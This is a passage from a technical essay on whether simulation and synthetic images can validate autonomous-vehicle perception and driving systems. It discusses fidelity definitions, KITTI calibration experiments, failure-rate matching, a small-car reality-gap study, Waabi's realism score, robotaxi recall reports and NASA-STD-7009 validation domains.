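where the sum covers every pair of a real image r and a synthetic image s. The simplest loss is 1 when the two safety results differ and 0 when they agree.

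The researchers tested the idea on 90 photographs from KITTI, a widely used collection of recorded drives, after removing repetitive ones by hand. They made three synthetic versions of each photograph. One imitates the look of the CARLA simulator. For the other two, a diffusion model generated a new image guided only by the photograph's outlines or only by its depth map. Making synthetic images from photographs ensures that the scenes match, but testers normally want images of scenes that nobody has photographed.

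Three publicly available detectors, FCOS, Faster R-CNN and SSD300, then processed all the images. The researchers treated an object as relevant to safety if it filled a large enough area of the picture, and called this an oversimplified substitute for a proper safety analysis. It would go wrong in some cases, since a child 25 metres away takes up less of the picture than a van at 60 metres. For each relevant object, they checked whether the detector found it in only one image of the pair.

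The filter adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness. Each setting could take five values from 0.8 to 1.2, which gives 125 combinations. The table lists the number of inconsistent detections across the 90 pairs for the best and the worst combination.

| Detector | CARLA style | From outlines | From depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
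| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

The best filter setting has between 3% and 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. We can learn little from this about how much calibration helps, because the natural baseline is the unfiltered images. Those are one of the 125 combinations (1.0 for all three settings), but the paper reports only the best and worst combinations. The choice of synthetic style mattered much more than the filter. For Faster R-CNN, switching from depth maps to the CARLA style cut the best result from 592 inconsistencies to 215, while the best and worst filter settings for depth maps differed by 18.

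Some of the spread could also be luck. Suppose the filters had no real effect and only flipped borderline detections at random, so that the total varied with a standard deviation of 3.5. The best and worst of 125 independent settings would still typically differ by about 18. I don't think luck explains everything, however, 

since eight of the nine best settings have the lowest sharpness on offer, 0.8. That looks like a real preference for softer images. It also puts the best value at the edge of the grid, so an even better one may lie beyond it.

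The totals combine missed failures and false alarms, which have very different consequences. For example, suppose one filter has 60 missed failures and 45 false alarms, and another has 20 missed failures and 103 false alarms. The method would rank the first higher because its total is lower (105 against 123), although it misses three times as many real failures. Zhao and Cheng later took up this problem with Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and other co-authors in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They write that false alarms may be tolerable, while hazards missed in simulation are catastrophic.

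The 2024 method can accommodate this, because users choose the loss and could count each missed failure as heavily as, say, ten false alarms. They couldn't ignore false alarms completely, because the best filter would then turn every image black. The detector would find nothing in simulation, so it would never pass a simulated test that it fails in reality.

### Some matching images or all of them?

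Even a perfect calibration score wouldn't provide the guarantee, because the definition requires only that there exists a matching real image on which the detector gives the same result. Suppose that 100 real images match the description of the night crossing, and that the detector misses the pedestrian in 5 of them. A synthetic image in which it finds the pedestrian has safety-aware fidelity because the result agrees with 95 of the real images, even though the detector fails on the other 5.

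A synthetic image in which the detector misses the pedestrian would also qualify, because it agrees with the other 5. The definition excludes an image only if its safety result never occurs in a matching real scene, so every synthetic image qualifies when the real results are mixed.

Cheng and colleagues say that they kept their definitions one-sided for simplicity, asking only whether something that happens on a synthetic image can also happen in reality. This is useful when a simulated test fails, because it shows that the failure isn't just a quirk of the simulator. To draw a conclusion from a pass, engineers need a stronger condition, in which ∀ means "for all":

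∀ r ∈ R(d): safe(f(s), d) = safe(f(r), d)

If this condition holds and the detector finds the synthetic pedestrian, it will also find the pedestrian in every real image that matches the description. Strictly, the condition has to hold only for synthetic images in which the detector finds the pedestrian.

In the example, no passing image can meet the condition, however good the generator is, because the system fails on five of the real images. One remedy is to make the description more detailed. If all five failures involve a dark coat outside the lamplight, engineers can add clothing and lighting to the list and test that case separately. But adding ten more attributes with three values each turns one description into 59,049.

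Generators also have to follow the extra detail, which can be hard. In a further experiment in the 2024 paper, the researchers had ChatGPT describe KITTI photographs and the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the scenes from those descriptions. They found it difficult to control how many vehicles appeared and where. Because the positions no longer matched, they compared the share of nearby objects that the detector missed instead of comparing individual objects. Comparing shares is another way to avoid the "all" problem, because it allows some matching scenes to fail and tests whether simulation reproduces the proportion that do.

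The difference between "some" and "all" also changes what a small collection of photographs can prove. Cheng and colleagues argue that using a sample in place of R(d) is conservative, and for their definition they are right. A match found in the sample is also a match in the full set, and the closest image in the sample can't be closer than the closest image overall:

min over sample of D(s, r) ≥ min over R(d) of D(s, r)

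So a small sample may lead engineers to reject a faithful image, but never to accept an unfaithful one. For the "all" condition, the image that matters is the one that differs most, and the inequality turns round:

max over sample of D(s, r) ≤ max over R(d) of D(s, r)

A small sample can make the synthetic image look better than it is. If engineers draw 10 of the 100 night photographs at random, they have a 58% chance of getting none of the five failures and seeing perfect agreement with a passing synthetic image. The experiment had only one photograph per scene, which makes "some" and "all" equivalent. In the night example, a single photograph would show a success 95% of the time.

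### Holding back data

Cheng and colleagues used the same 90 pairs to choose the best filter settings and to score them. They acknowledge that they are assuming the settings will also suit new scenes that have no photograph, and they leave an evaluation with separate calibration and test data to future work.

In its handbook for applying NASA-STD-7009, NASA (2026) warns that some models, particularly those based on machine learning, can fit the validation data so closely that they give good results there and poor results elsewhere. NASA recommends tuning on only a portion of the data and using the rest to validate the tuning. It also notes that a single change can improve the match for one scenario and cause problems in others.

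For the KITTI experiment, a team could use 60 pairs to choose the filter and report its score on the other 30. NASA also advises setting the acceptance criteria before validation begins, so that the results don't influence them. The team would therefore write down beforehand how many missed failures it will accept. It should also keep all photographs from the same drive in the same set, because consecutive frames are almost identical and splitting a drive would put near-copies of the tuning images in the test set.

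Holding back some of the data doesn't help if all of it is unrepresentative, and the handbook also warns of this bias. KITTI's photographs show German roads in daylight, so no split of them could show whether softer images also suit tests of a crossing in the dark.

According to a NASA flowchart, engineers should return to the model's concept if calibration can't produce the required match. That seems to apply to the images made from depth maps, because adjusting contrast, brightness and sharpness can't correct a car with the wrong shape. At the best of 125 settings, Faster R-CNN still had 592 inconsistent detections, more than six per image.

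Synthetic data that improves a model's training still needs to be validated before it is used for testing. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly judged synthetic drone images by whether they improve a model's training, and that data useful for training may not be valid for testing.

### Comparing the evidence behind a decision

*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), which Cheng and Zhao co-wrote, was the first follow-up to hold back data, and it also added a new kind of fidelity. Safaei and colleagues observe that a network can give the same output for different reasons. It might steer left in the photograph because of a pedestrian, but in the synthetic image because of a road sign. Their measure, decisive-feature fidelity, compares the parts of each image that determine the output.

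To find those parts, a program searches for the smallest change to the image that would alter the network's output. It records where the change falls, averages the result over several random starts, and reduces it to a map of 16 by 16 cells. The distance between the real and synthetic maps is the average squared difference between their cells. A smaller network then learns to choose generator settings that bring the synthetic images, the outputs they produce and their maps all closer to the real ones. It needs photographs only during training, so engineers can then apply it to scenes without them.

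The researchers used 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and matching images from Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of the same drives. They calibrated on 1,701 pairs and tested on the other 425, using one network that steers, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. On the test pairs, output agreement improved for all three networks, and the map distance fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. The gain was large for steering and small for the other two relative to the distances in the calibration pairs, 90% of which were below 0.064, 0.570 and 0.582 respectively.

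This answers the objection about scoring on the calibration data, at least within one dataset. It is less clear how new the test images were. The paper describes an 80/20 split by scene, but the 425 test images are a fifth of the total to the nearest image, which would be unlikely if the team had held back whole scenes. If it instead held back a fifth of each scene, near-identical frames could be in both the calibration and test sets. Because the comparison is with uncalibrated images, it also doesn't separate the benefit of comparing maps from that of the other two aims.

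The "some" problem remains because a synthetic image still needs to match only one real image. The calibration no longer targets safety results, and the paper leaves the connection between decisive features and safety-aware fidelity to future work.

A follow-up a year later, with fewer test images, did not reproduce the improvement. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) retrained ten image generators. They trained one only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI images and the other nine with additional aims, such as matching outputs or decisive features. On 96 pairs, none of the nine scored significantly better on decisive features than the plain generator for any of the three driving networks. The largest average improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation, although with so few pairs the study could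 have missed a modest effect. The earlier study involved adjusting a few settings, while the later one involved retraining the generators under a stricter protocol, so the researchers can't say which change led to the different result.

All three generators tuned for the steering network in this study produced badly degraded images. Yet one of them had the highest agreement with real photographs on drivable area of all ten generators, with an overlap of 0.58 against 0.38 for the plain generator. A calibration that rewards matching outputs could therefore favour images that engineers would reject. Even the plain generator's images differed from the renderings it was trained to imitate by about 9% of the brightness range per pixel. That difference is far too large to be invisible, so the lemma about pixel similarity offers little help with generators like these.

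Safaei and colleagues also looked for images that seemed faithful in appearance and output even though the network relied on different evidence. They found 426 among 2,880 cases (14.8%), compared with the 13.5% expected if agreement in appearance and output were unrelated to the evidence used. Such agreement is therefore a very weak indicator of whether the network uses the same evidence.

It is uncertain how well the maps measure that evidence. In one encouraging check, the researchers trained a steering network to read its answer from a small patch planted in the image, and the map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance. But when they computed the distances with a second explanation method, the two methods agreed well for drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but not for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The researchers conclude that a large mismatch can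 be a reason to reject simulation evidence, but a small one is not evidence that safety transfers to the road.

*C-DFF*, a related tool by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), helps engineers find out what to repair by sorting the decisive parts of an image by what they show, such as road, sky or traffic signs. The steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, in the synthetic images than in the photographs. The researchers set thresholds on three scenes so that 90% of pairs passed, then applied them to two whole scenes they had held back. In those scenes, 97% of pairs passed for drivable area and slightly under 90% for steering and lane lines. The thresholds carried over fairly well within the dataset, but the researchers say the thresholds are not safety guarantees, and they don't propose a way to calibrate the generator.

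### Matching failure rates instead of images

Zhao and colleagues come closest to solving the "some" problem, by comparing failure rates across many scenarios. They say that a simulator has risk estimation fidelity if

Pr(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| < ε) > 1 − α

where θ̂_s and θ̂_r are the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests, ε is the largest difference allowed, and 1 − α is the required confidence. Five failures in 100 real scenes now count as 5%, and a simulator that shows none is off by 5 percentage points.

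In their worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The results give only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After improvements, a new set of 2,000 simulated scenarios produces 58 near-misses (2.9%), and the simulator just passes.

Zhao and colleagues don't intend the measure to replace comparisons of individual images, because similar rates can hide different failures. They also warn that if failures are rare, a small real sample will often contain none, so a simulator that also misses them may match the sample and be approved.

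The procedure also reuses data in a way that NASA advises against. When a simulator fails, the team reconfigures it and runs new simulations, but compares them with the same 500 road scenarios. After enough attempts, a simulator may pass because it has come to fit that sample. Holding back half of the road scenarios for the final check would avoid this, but if near-misses occurred at the same rate in the 250 held back, the improved simulator would reach only 87% confidence and fail. To get back to 95%, the team would need about 500 new road scenarios.

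## How well simulated and real outcomes agree

The safety argument rests on the assumption that a car's simulated and real tests have the same outcomes, at least where engineers have validated the simulator. Similar failure rates can't show this, because the tests that fail in simulation may not be the ones that fail in reality. The most direct evidence comes from running the same tests in both and recording whether the car passes or fails each time. Researchers have published many comparisons of simulation with reality, but few that count failures.

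### What researchers have compared

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 132 compare simulation directly with matching real data. Only 34 of the 235 report a safety outcome such as collisions or near misses, and only 8 report passes and failures or how often the automated system disengaged. The survey covers peer-reviewed research in English since 2018, so it leaves out any tests that companies have not published.

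Many studies measure the sensor data instead. Eighteen use the Fréchet inception distance or a similar score. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of features that a neural network extracts from the real and synthetic images. Shuffling the synthetic images wouldn't change the distance, so it can't show whether the generator got any particular scene right. Average precision, which 27 studies use, summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are false. A detector could have the same average precision on real and synthetic images while missing different pedestrians in each.

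Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the steps that would connect such numbers to safety. A flaw in the simulation may change how the car drives, and that change may alter the test result, but each step needs its own evidence. Better images might not affect the driving, whereas a small timing error could change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time. Hu and colleagues gave evidence for the first step by showing that realistic brake lights changed how the tested car drove. Sagmeister and colleagues compared paths around a race track, and the KITTI experiment's count of inconsistent detections did not separate missed failures from false alarms.

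Some teams avoid the cost of physical tests by running several simulators and checking where their results agree. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with a real car. For instance, if two simulators use the same overly sensitive camera model, the driving system would detect a pedestrian in the dark in both, though a real car might miss them.

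The survey includes relatively few studies of the newest kinds of simulator. Among the studies that try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, six use neural rendering, which reconstructs scenes from recordings, and fourteen use diffusion models.

### A small car in two rooms

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) report an unusually complete set of outcomes in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small car around indoor tracks with lane markings and two obstacles, and built a simulated copy of the car and the rooms. They counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

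The researchers tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that steers directly from camera images, which they trained on 50 laps in the first room. The other finds obstacles with a depth sensor that works much like lidar, plans a path around them and follows it. On the easy course, both obstacles stood on straight sections where the car could detect them early. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. A second room had a different floor, narrower lane markings and an unfamiliar background.

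Besides the real car and the pure simulation, the researchers used two hybrids. In the first, the real car moved around the room but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the simulator added selected objects, such as obstacles, to the data from the car's real sensors. The table lists failures out of total runs. The researchers did not use the first hybrid in the second room.

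| System and course | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, second room | 3/3 | 0/3 | – | 3/3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Depth sensor, second room | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/3 |

The real car failed 7 of its 29 runs (24%) and the simulated car failed 5 of 29 (17%). These rates look fairly close, but the two cars never failed in the same situation. The simulation missed all seven real failures, a miss rate of 100%, and its own five failures were all false alarms. The outcomes agreed only in the 17 runs (59%) where neither car failed.

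With the same camera network, the simulator predicted failures that did not happen on one real course and missed failures that did happen in another room. A team could not fully correct for this with a safety margin, because a stricter pass mark would not remove the false alarms on the first course and would catch the missed failures in the second room only if the simulated car had come close to failing there.

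These comparisons rest on few runs. If the real and simulated cars were equally likely to fail, all four of the depth-sensor system's failures would still fall on the real side by chance about once in 26 tries. For the camera network's three failures in the second room, the figure is once in 20. The false alarms on the hard course are harder to attribute to luck, since chance would produce them once in 252 tries. The researchers also kept running the real car until it had succeeded at least four times, so the 4-in-8 failure rate depends partly on when they stopped. Repeated runs on one course also don't show how a system would perform on a new one. The table covers six combinations of system and course, and pure simulation gave misleading results in three of them.

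The study shows that a simulator can have a miss rate of 100% even when engineers have copied the track, the floor and the car with some care. It would be wrong to apply that rate to commercial simulators, because the study used a toy-sized car and a network trained in a single room. A company with thousands of hours of recordings should do better.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small physical car with its simulated copy. It found critical shortcomings in the simulation, but the outcomes of some kinds of test did carry over to the physical car. In other cases, the driving network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict the real outcome. If that holds for larger cars, it could help a team choose which simulated results to check on a track.

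### Tracing the disagreement to the sensors

To find out why the depth-sensor system failed, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco bypassed its sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs on the hard course. So the real car had been failing because it perceived the obstacles badly, and the simulated sensor's data was too clean to reproduce the problem.

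The camera network's false alarms also came from the sensor data. The network failed all five runs on the hard course in pure simulation, and all five when the real car moved but received simulated images. It passed every run with mixed-reality images. Better simulation of the car's motion wouldn't have helped, since the network still failed with real motion and simulated images.

The simulated motion had large errors. At a fixed throttle setting, the simulated car travelled about 30% farther than the real one. Its turning radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m in left turns, but the error was only 0.16 m in right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulated car had been tuned on right turns, while the real car steers differently to each side. A simulation calibrated under one set of conditions may be inaccurate under others.

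Yet when both cars knew where the obstacles were, their paths differed by only 0.25 m. The steering software constantly corrects the car's course, which may be why a 45% error in turning radius had so little effect on the paths. Measuring that error separately, as V&V 20 allows, would show its size but not whether it could change a test result.

The path difference here is the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to finish, without either turning back. In pure simulation, this distance was between 0.31 and 0.53 m in the three cases where the outcomes matched, and between 1.37 and 3.73 m in the three where they didn't. That supports using path differences to judge a simulator, but part of the larger distances may reflect the failures themselves, because a car that leaves the track early has a shorter path.

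The first hybrid shows why the location of a failure also matters. With simulated sensor data, the depth-sensor system failed twice in eight runs on the hard course, compared with four failures for the real car, but it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place. In mixed reality, the collisions happened where the real ones did, and only the lane departures differed somewhat in place and timing. A team that records only "pass" or "fail" could credit a simulator with finding a fault it missed.

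### Agreeing 99.9% of the time

Suppose a team runs 10,000 paired tests, and the real car fails 10 of them. A simulator that predicts a pass every time would match the real result in 9,990 tests, or 99.9%, but miss all 10 failures. The table compares this simulator with two other hypothetical ones.

| Simulator | Real failures shown | False alarms | Agreement | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
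| B: shows half the failures | 5 of 10 | 5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| C: shows nearly all of them | 9 of 10 | 90 | 99.1% | 10% |

Simulator C has the lowest agreement, but it is the only one of the three that would be very useful for finding dangerous faults. Engineers would have to investigate 99 simulated failures to find 9 real ones. That is tedious, but probably worth it if the failures involve pedestrians. The agreement figure does not reflect this usefulness because 9,990 of the 10,000 comparisons concern tests that the real car passes.

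Failures are also the cases where a small simulation error is most likely to change the result. In the night crossing, the car needs to detect the pedestrian at least 23 m away. Suppose that, across 10,000 real scenes, the detection distance follows a bell curve with an average of 30 m and a standard deviation of 3 m. The car then detects the pedestrian too late in about 98 scenes. Now suppose the simulator makes the pedestrian slightly too visible, so the detection distance is 1 m longer in every simulated scene. A scene with a real detection distance of 35 m still passes, but a real failure at 22.5 m becomes a simulated pass. The simulator shows only 38 of the 98 failures. Its average detection distance is off by 3% and its pass/fail result matches reality in 99.4% of scenes, but it misses 61% of the failures.

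The benchmarks that Lambertenghi and colleagues call for would therefore separate routine scenes from those where the system barely passes or barely fails. Agreement between simulated and real outcomes is easy to achieve in routine scenes and is only weak evidence of agreement in the close cases.

Even an accurate simulator can have a high miss rate, because real cars don't behave identically every time. The depth-sensor system, for example, failed four of eight runs of the same course. If a real car fails a scene 10% of the time because of random sensor noise, it will also fail 10% of the time in a perfect simulator, but usually not in the same runs. Matching the runs one by one would give a miss rate of 90%. To separate this randomness from simulator error, a team has to repeat each scene in simulation and on the track and compare the failure rates. Repeated track runs are expensive, especially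 for failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

Waabi, a company developing self-driving trucks, publishes a single realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. In *Simulator realism*, Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun (2025), calls this score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator replicates real driving. Waabi describes the figure as an average on its technology page.

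The method has real strengths. Waabi recreates a recorded drive in simulation, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light, and uses the reconstruction to start the test. The simulator then runs in closed loop, usually for tens of seconds, with the same version of the driving software as in the real truck. The other vehicles react to the truck. Waabi then compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

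Comparing a simulated drive with a real one tests the whole system, including the delays in its computers and the truck's gear changes, which comparing images can't do. Urtasun also prefers paired drives to overall statistics, because a simulated truck and a real one might brake hard equally often but for different reasons.

The 99.7% is hard to interpret because Urtasun doesn't explain what the distance is relative to, or how many pairs Waabi used. If it is relative to the distance travelled, the remaining 0.3% is 1.7 m for a truck that drives 556 m, which takes 20 seconds at 100 km/h. Along the road, this is a difference of 0.06 seconds, which rarely matters. Sideways, it would put the truck partly in the next lane, since a truck about 2.6 m wide has only half a metre to spare on each side of a typical American freeway lane.

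On the same assumption, a simulation that misses a failure can still score very well. In the emergency stop used to illustrate V&V 20, the simulated car stopped just short of the pedestrian, but the real one needed another metre and hit them. If each car has driven for about 20 seconds at 50 km/h, or 278 m, their final positions differ by less than 0.4% of the distance travelled. Their paths also match almost perfectly until the last moment, so the pair would score at least 99.6%.

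A larger disagreement between one real test and its simulation can have little effect on the average score. Urtasun notes that if the simulator fails to reproduce a false detection that made the real truck brake hard, the two paths will be very different. That pair would have a low score, but if 999 pairs score 99.8% and one scores 50%, the average is still 99.75%. Publishing the lowest scores, with the outcome of each test, would be more useful than reporting the average more precisely.

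Waabi's five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%. In them, the truck makes room for a vehicle on the shoulder, takes an exit, passes a slower truck and twice lets traffic merge. The truck handles these ordinary manoeuvres well, so they can't show whether the simulator would reproduce a mistake. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that showing a match across many situations would more or less prove that simulation is no different from reality. This conclusion would hold only for situations like those compared, and dangerous ones are scarce in recorded drives and risky to stage.

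Mixed reality testing partly avoids this problem. Waabi's *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* describes a real truck on a test track that responds to virtual road users, such as distracted pedestrians, which the simulator adds to its camera and lidar data. The truck can fail to stop without hurting anyone. In the small-car study, mixed reality was the only alternative to real testing that reproduced the number of failures in every case.

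This method still relies on the simulator for the pedestrian at the night crossing, although the street, camera and brakes would be real. If the simulator makes a dark coat too easy to see, the real car will detect the virtual pedestrian too early. The team would still need some runs with a physical dummy to check how the coat looks to the camera.

### Simulation in recall reports

Robotaxi recalls are a different kind of evidence because each starts from a known fault on real roads. When US manufacturers recall vehicles, they file a report with NHTSA that describes the defect and includes a chronology of how they learned of it. If a developer had seen the fault in simulation first, or had tested for it and found nothing, the chronology would be a natural place to mention it.

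Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes simulation as a way to check repairs. After a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025, it found the cause, wrote a software update and tested it in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E029* (2025). It released the update within a week of confirming the cause. The following month in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) records that the company again used both simulation and vehicle tests after the event.

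Three Waymo recall reports from 2025 and 2026 do not mention simulation. The first concerns robotaxis that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no trouble until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars, the software then wrongly identified the car as blocking the bus. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, a few days after deploying the release widely, and found it by monitoring cars on the road. There were no collisions, but the cars received 12 citations.

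Waymo had finished installing a fix by November 17, after what it called "successful validation" in its report, without explaining what that involved. Almost a year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after the fix was in place. The incidents may not all have the same cause. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is also investigating the incidents in Austin.

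The second report, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers freeway construction zones. It lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs, and seven cars that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. In June, Waymo updated the whole fleet to recognize construction zones better. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying such incidents had recurred after earlier corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

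The reports don't establish that Waymo's simulator missed these faults. Perhaps Waymo simulated a school bus with the August release and the simulated car stayed stopped, in which case simulation and reality disagreed. Or perhaps nobody ran the right test, because the feature had worked for so long. In that case, the simulator could have been accurate and the choice of tests at fault. Waymo might also have seen a problem in simulation and underestimated it.

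The third case shows how comparing simulated and real images can miss a fault. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the mistake came after detection, the car would have passed a test of its detector alone, even if the detector responded to a synthetic flood exactly as it did to the real one.

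Waymo could settle part of the question by recreating the school bus and construction incidents in simulation with the software the cars were running at the time. If the simulated cars also drove on, the simulator could have revealed the fault, and Waymo should look at how it chooses tests. If they stopped, Waymo would have found real failures that the simulator does not reproduce. It would need to use the version of the simulator from before the incidents, because engineers who know what went wrong can adjust a simulation until the failure appears.

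## The validated domain and the conditions of real roads

Paired tests show whether a simulator agrees with reality in the conditions that engineers tried. The third premise of the safety claim requires the validated domain to cover the whole operational design domain, which is much larger. For the night crossing, a team might compare simulated and track tests at four speeds and three levels of street lighting, but the car will meet pedestrians in thousands of other combinations of weather, clothing and traffic.

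### Two definitions of the domain of validation

NASA-STD-7009 defines the domain of validation twice, and the two definitions can describe different regions. The list of terms defines it as the region enclosing every set of inputs for which the simulation's "responses compare favorably with the referent". The appendix on grading defines it as "the region enclosing all validation points", the conditions where engineers made a comparison and found it favourable.

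The first definition concerns how the simulator would perform, whether or not anyone has checked, so engineers cannot find the region's boundary without testing. They can draw the second region because they know where their validation points are, but it includes untested conditions between those points. Suppose a team has validated the night crossing at 30 km/h on a wet road and at 50 km/h on a dry one. A rectangle around those two points includes 50 km/h on a wet road, an untested condition that is harder than either test.

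NASA gives no rule for how tightly to draw the region around the validation points, and with many conditions the choice makes a large difference. A team might start from average conditions and test the two extremes of one condition at a time. With two conditions, the four tests form a diamond that fills half of the square around them. With ten conditions, there are 20 tests, and the smallest convex region that contains them fills one part in 3.6 million of the box that spans every condition's full range. Both the convex region and the box contain all the validation points, but the box also includes the combination of a wet road, a dark coat and oncoming headlights, each of which the team tested only in otherwise average conditions.

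The domain also depends on which result the team compares. NASA notes that each output may have its own domain, so a simulator might predict braking distance well from 30 to 70 km/h but detection distance only on dry nights. A team that needs both results has to stay where the two domains overlap. The minimum requirement for a favourable comparison is that the uncertainty ranges of simulation and measurement overlap, so a team that sets no stricter criterion could enlarge its domain by measuring less precisely.

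### Where the simulator runs and where the car drives

Even a carefully defined domain of validation is easy to confuse with three other regions. The table shows how the four might differ for the night crossing.

| Region | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the model | Inputs for which the simulator can produce results | Any lamp brightness, any rainfall, pedestrians of any height |
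| Domain of validation | Inputs for which simulation and referent agree | Dry road, 30 to 50 km/h, adult dummy |
| Domain of real operation | Conditions the car has met or is intended to meet | Every crossing on the streets it serves |
| Operational design domain | Conditions for which the makers designed the car | "Urban roads, up to 50 km/h, day and night, no heavy rain" |

The limits of the model are the widest bounds within which the simulator works at all. NASA allows engineers to use a simulator outside its domain of validation if they stay within these limits. A learned scene generator has very wide limits because it will produce a picture for almost any request. Its ability to draw a flooded street at night is therefore not evidence that the picture is accurate enough for a test.

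The operational design domain is usually described in words. Developers use it to filter out irrelevant test scenarios, according to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Comparing it with a domain of validation is harder, because a domain of validation consists of ranges of simulator inputs. "No heavy rain" has to become a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour, and drops on the lens may still affect the detector more than the rainfall does. The description may also omit things that affect the detector, such as people's clothing.

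A car can leave its operational design domain during a trip, for instance when heavy rain suddenly starts. According to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025), the system must then activate a fallback, which may mean driving in a reduced mode or moving to a state of minimal risk. Both the rain and the fallback are part of the car's real operation, so covering only the domain's written description omits some of the driving that most needs testing.

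Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, classify simulations by how much the validation domain overlaps with the domain where engineers want to apply the simulation. They consider complete overlap normal in engineering design. Partial overlap is less common and occurs in cases such as the crash response of a new car structure. If there is no overlap, engineers have to extrapolate with both physical models and statistics. They believe this is the case for many systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

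Driving simulations seem to belong in the middle group at best. Some of their scenes closely resemble validated ones, but others combine conditions that have never been tested together. Oberkampf and colleagues call validation results "historical statements", which record how accurate a model was in particular cases and support only an inference about new ones. They write that for most models that couple physical processes, human behaviour and computer-controlled systems, nobody can meaningfully assess predictive accuracy except very near the calibration data. They were thinking of military and economic models, but a closed-loop simulation of a car, its software and a pedestrian couples the same three things.

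### Solar arrays and street crossings

NASA rates validation on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 4 requires validation points that "completely span" the domain in which the real system operates, favourable comparisons for every output, and measurements from either the real system in its operating environment or a more detailed simulation that meets the same conditions. At level 3, the points have to span the domain "significantly" and a representative environment is enough. A closed track with a dummy is a representative environment, so track tests alone would bring validation of the night crossing to level 3 at most.

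In its handbook, NASA gives an example that it considers good enough for level 4. Engineers needed to predict how much power the solar arrays on the International Space Station would produce when other parts of the station shaded them. Their simulation used simplified shapes for the station and largely ignored sunlight reflected from nearby hardware. They compared it with video images from orbit and with the measured current from the arrays. The simulation matched well despite its simplifications, and NASA judges that the validation points completely spanned the domain of operation.

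That judgment is plausible because the problem is constrained. The station's shape is known, its orbit repeats, and the shadows follow from the positions of the Sun, the station and the arrays. The handbook plots the current from two arrays over about an hour of an orbit, but it doesn't list the Sun angles and array positions that the comparisons covered. Without that list, readers can't fully check the word "completely", even for a problem this constrained.

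Nothing comparable to an orbit limits the conditions a car meets on a street. The night crossing can be described by ten attributes: the car's speed, street lighting, rainfall, water on the road, oncoming headlights, parked cars, and the pedestrian's clothing, height, speed and direction. If each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each combination once on a track would take about 186 years at one test every ten minutes, around the clock. An eleventh attribute with five values would increase that to more than 900 years.

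One test per combination would not be enough either, because a description of a street scene matches countless different images and one paired test compares only one of them. A validation point for the solar arrays, by contrast, fixes nearly everything that affects the current. To have 95% confidence that simulation and reality disagree in fewer than 5% of the scenes matching a description, the team would need 59 randomly chosen pairs for each combination, without a single disagreement.

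### Between two tested conditions

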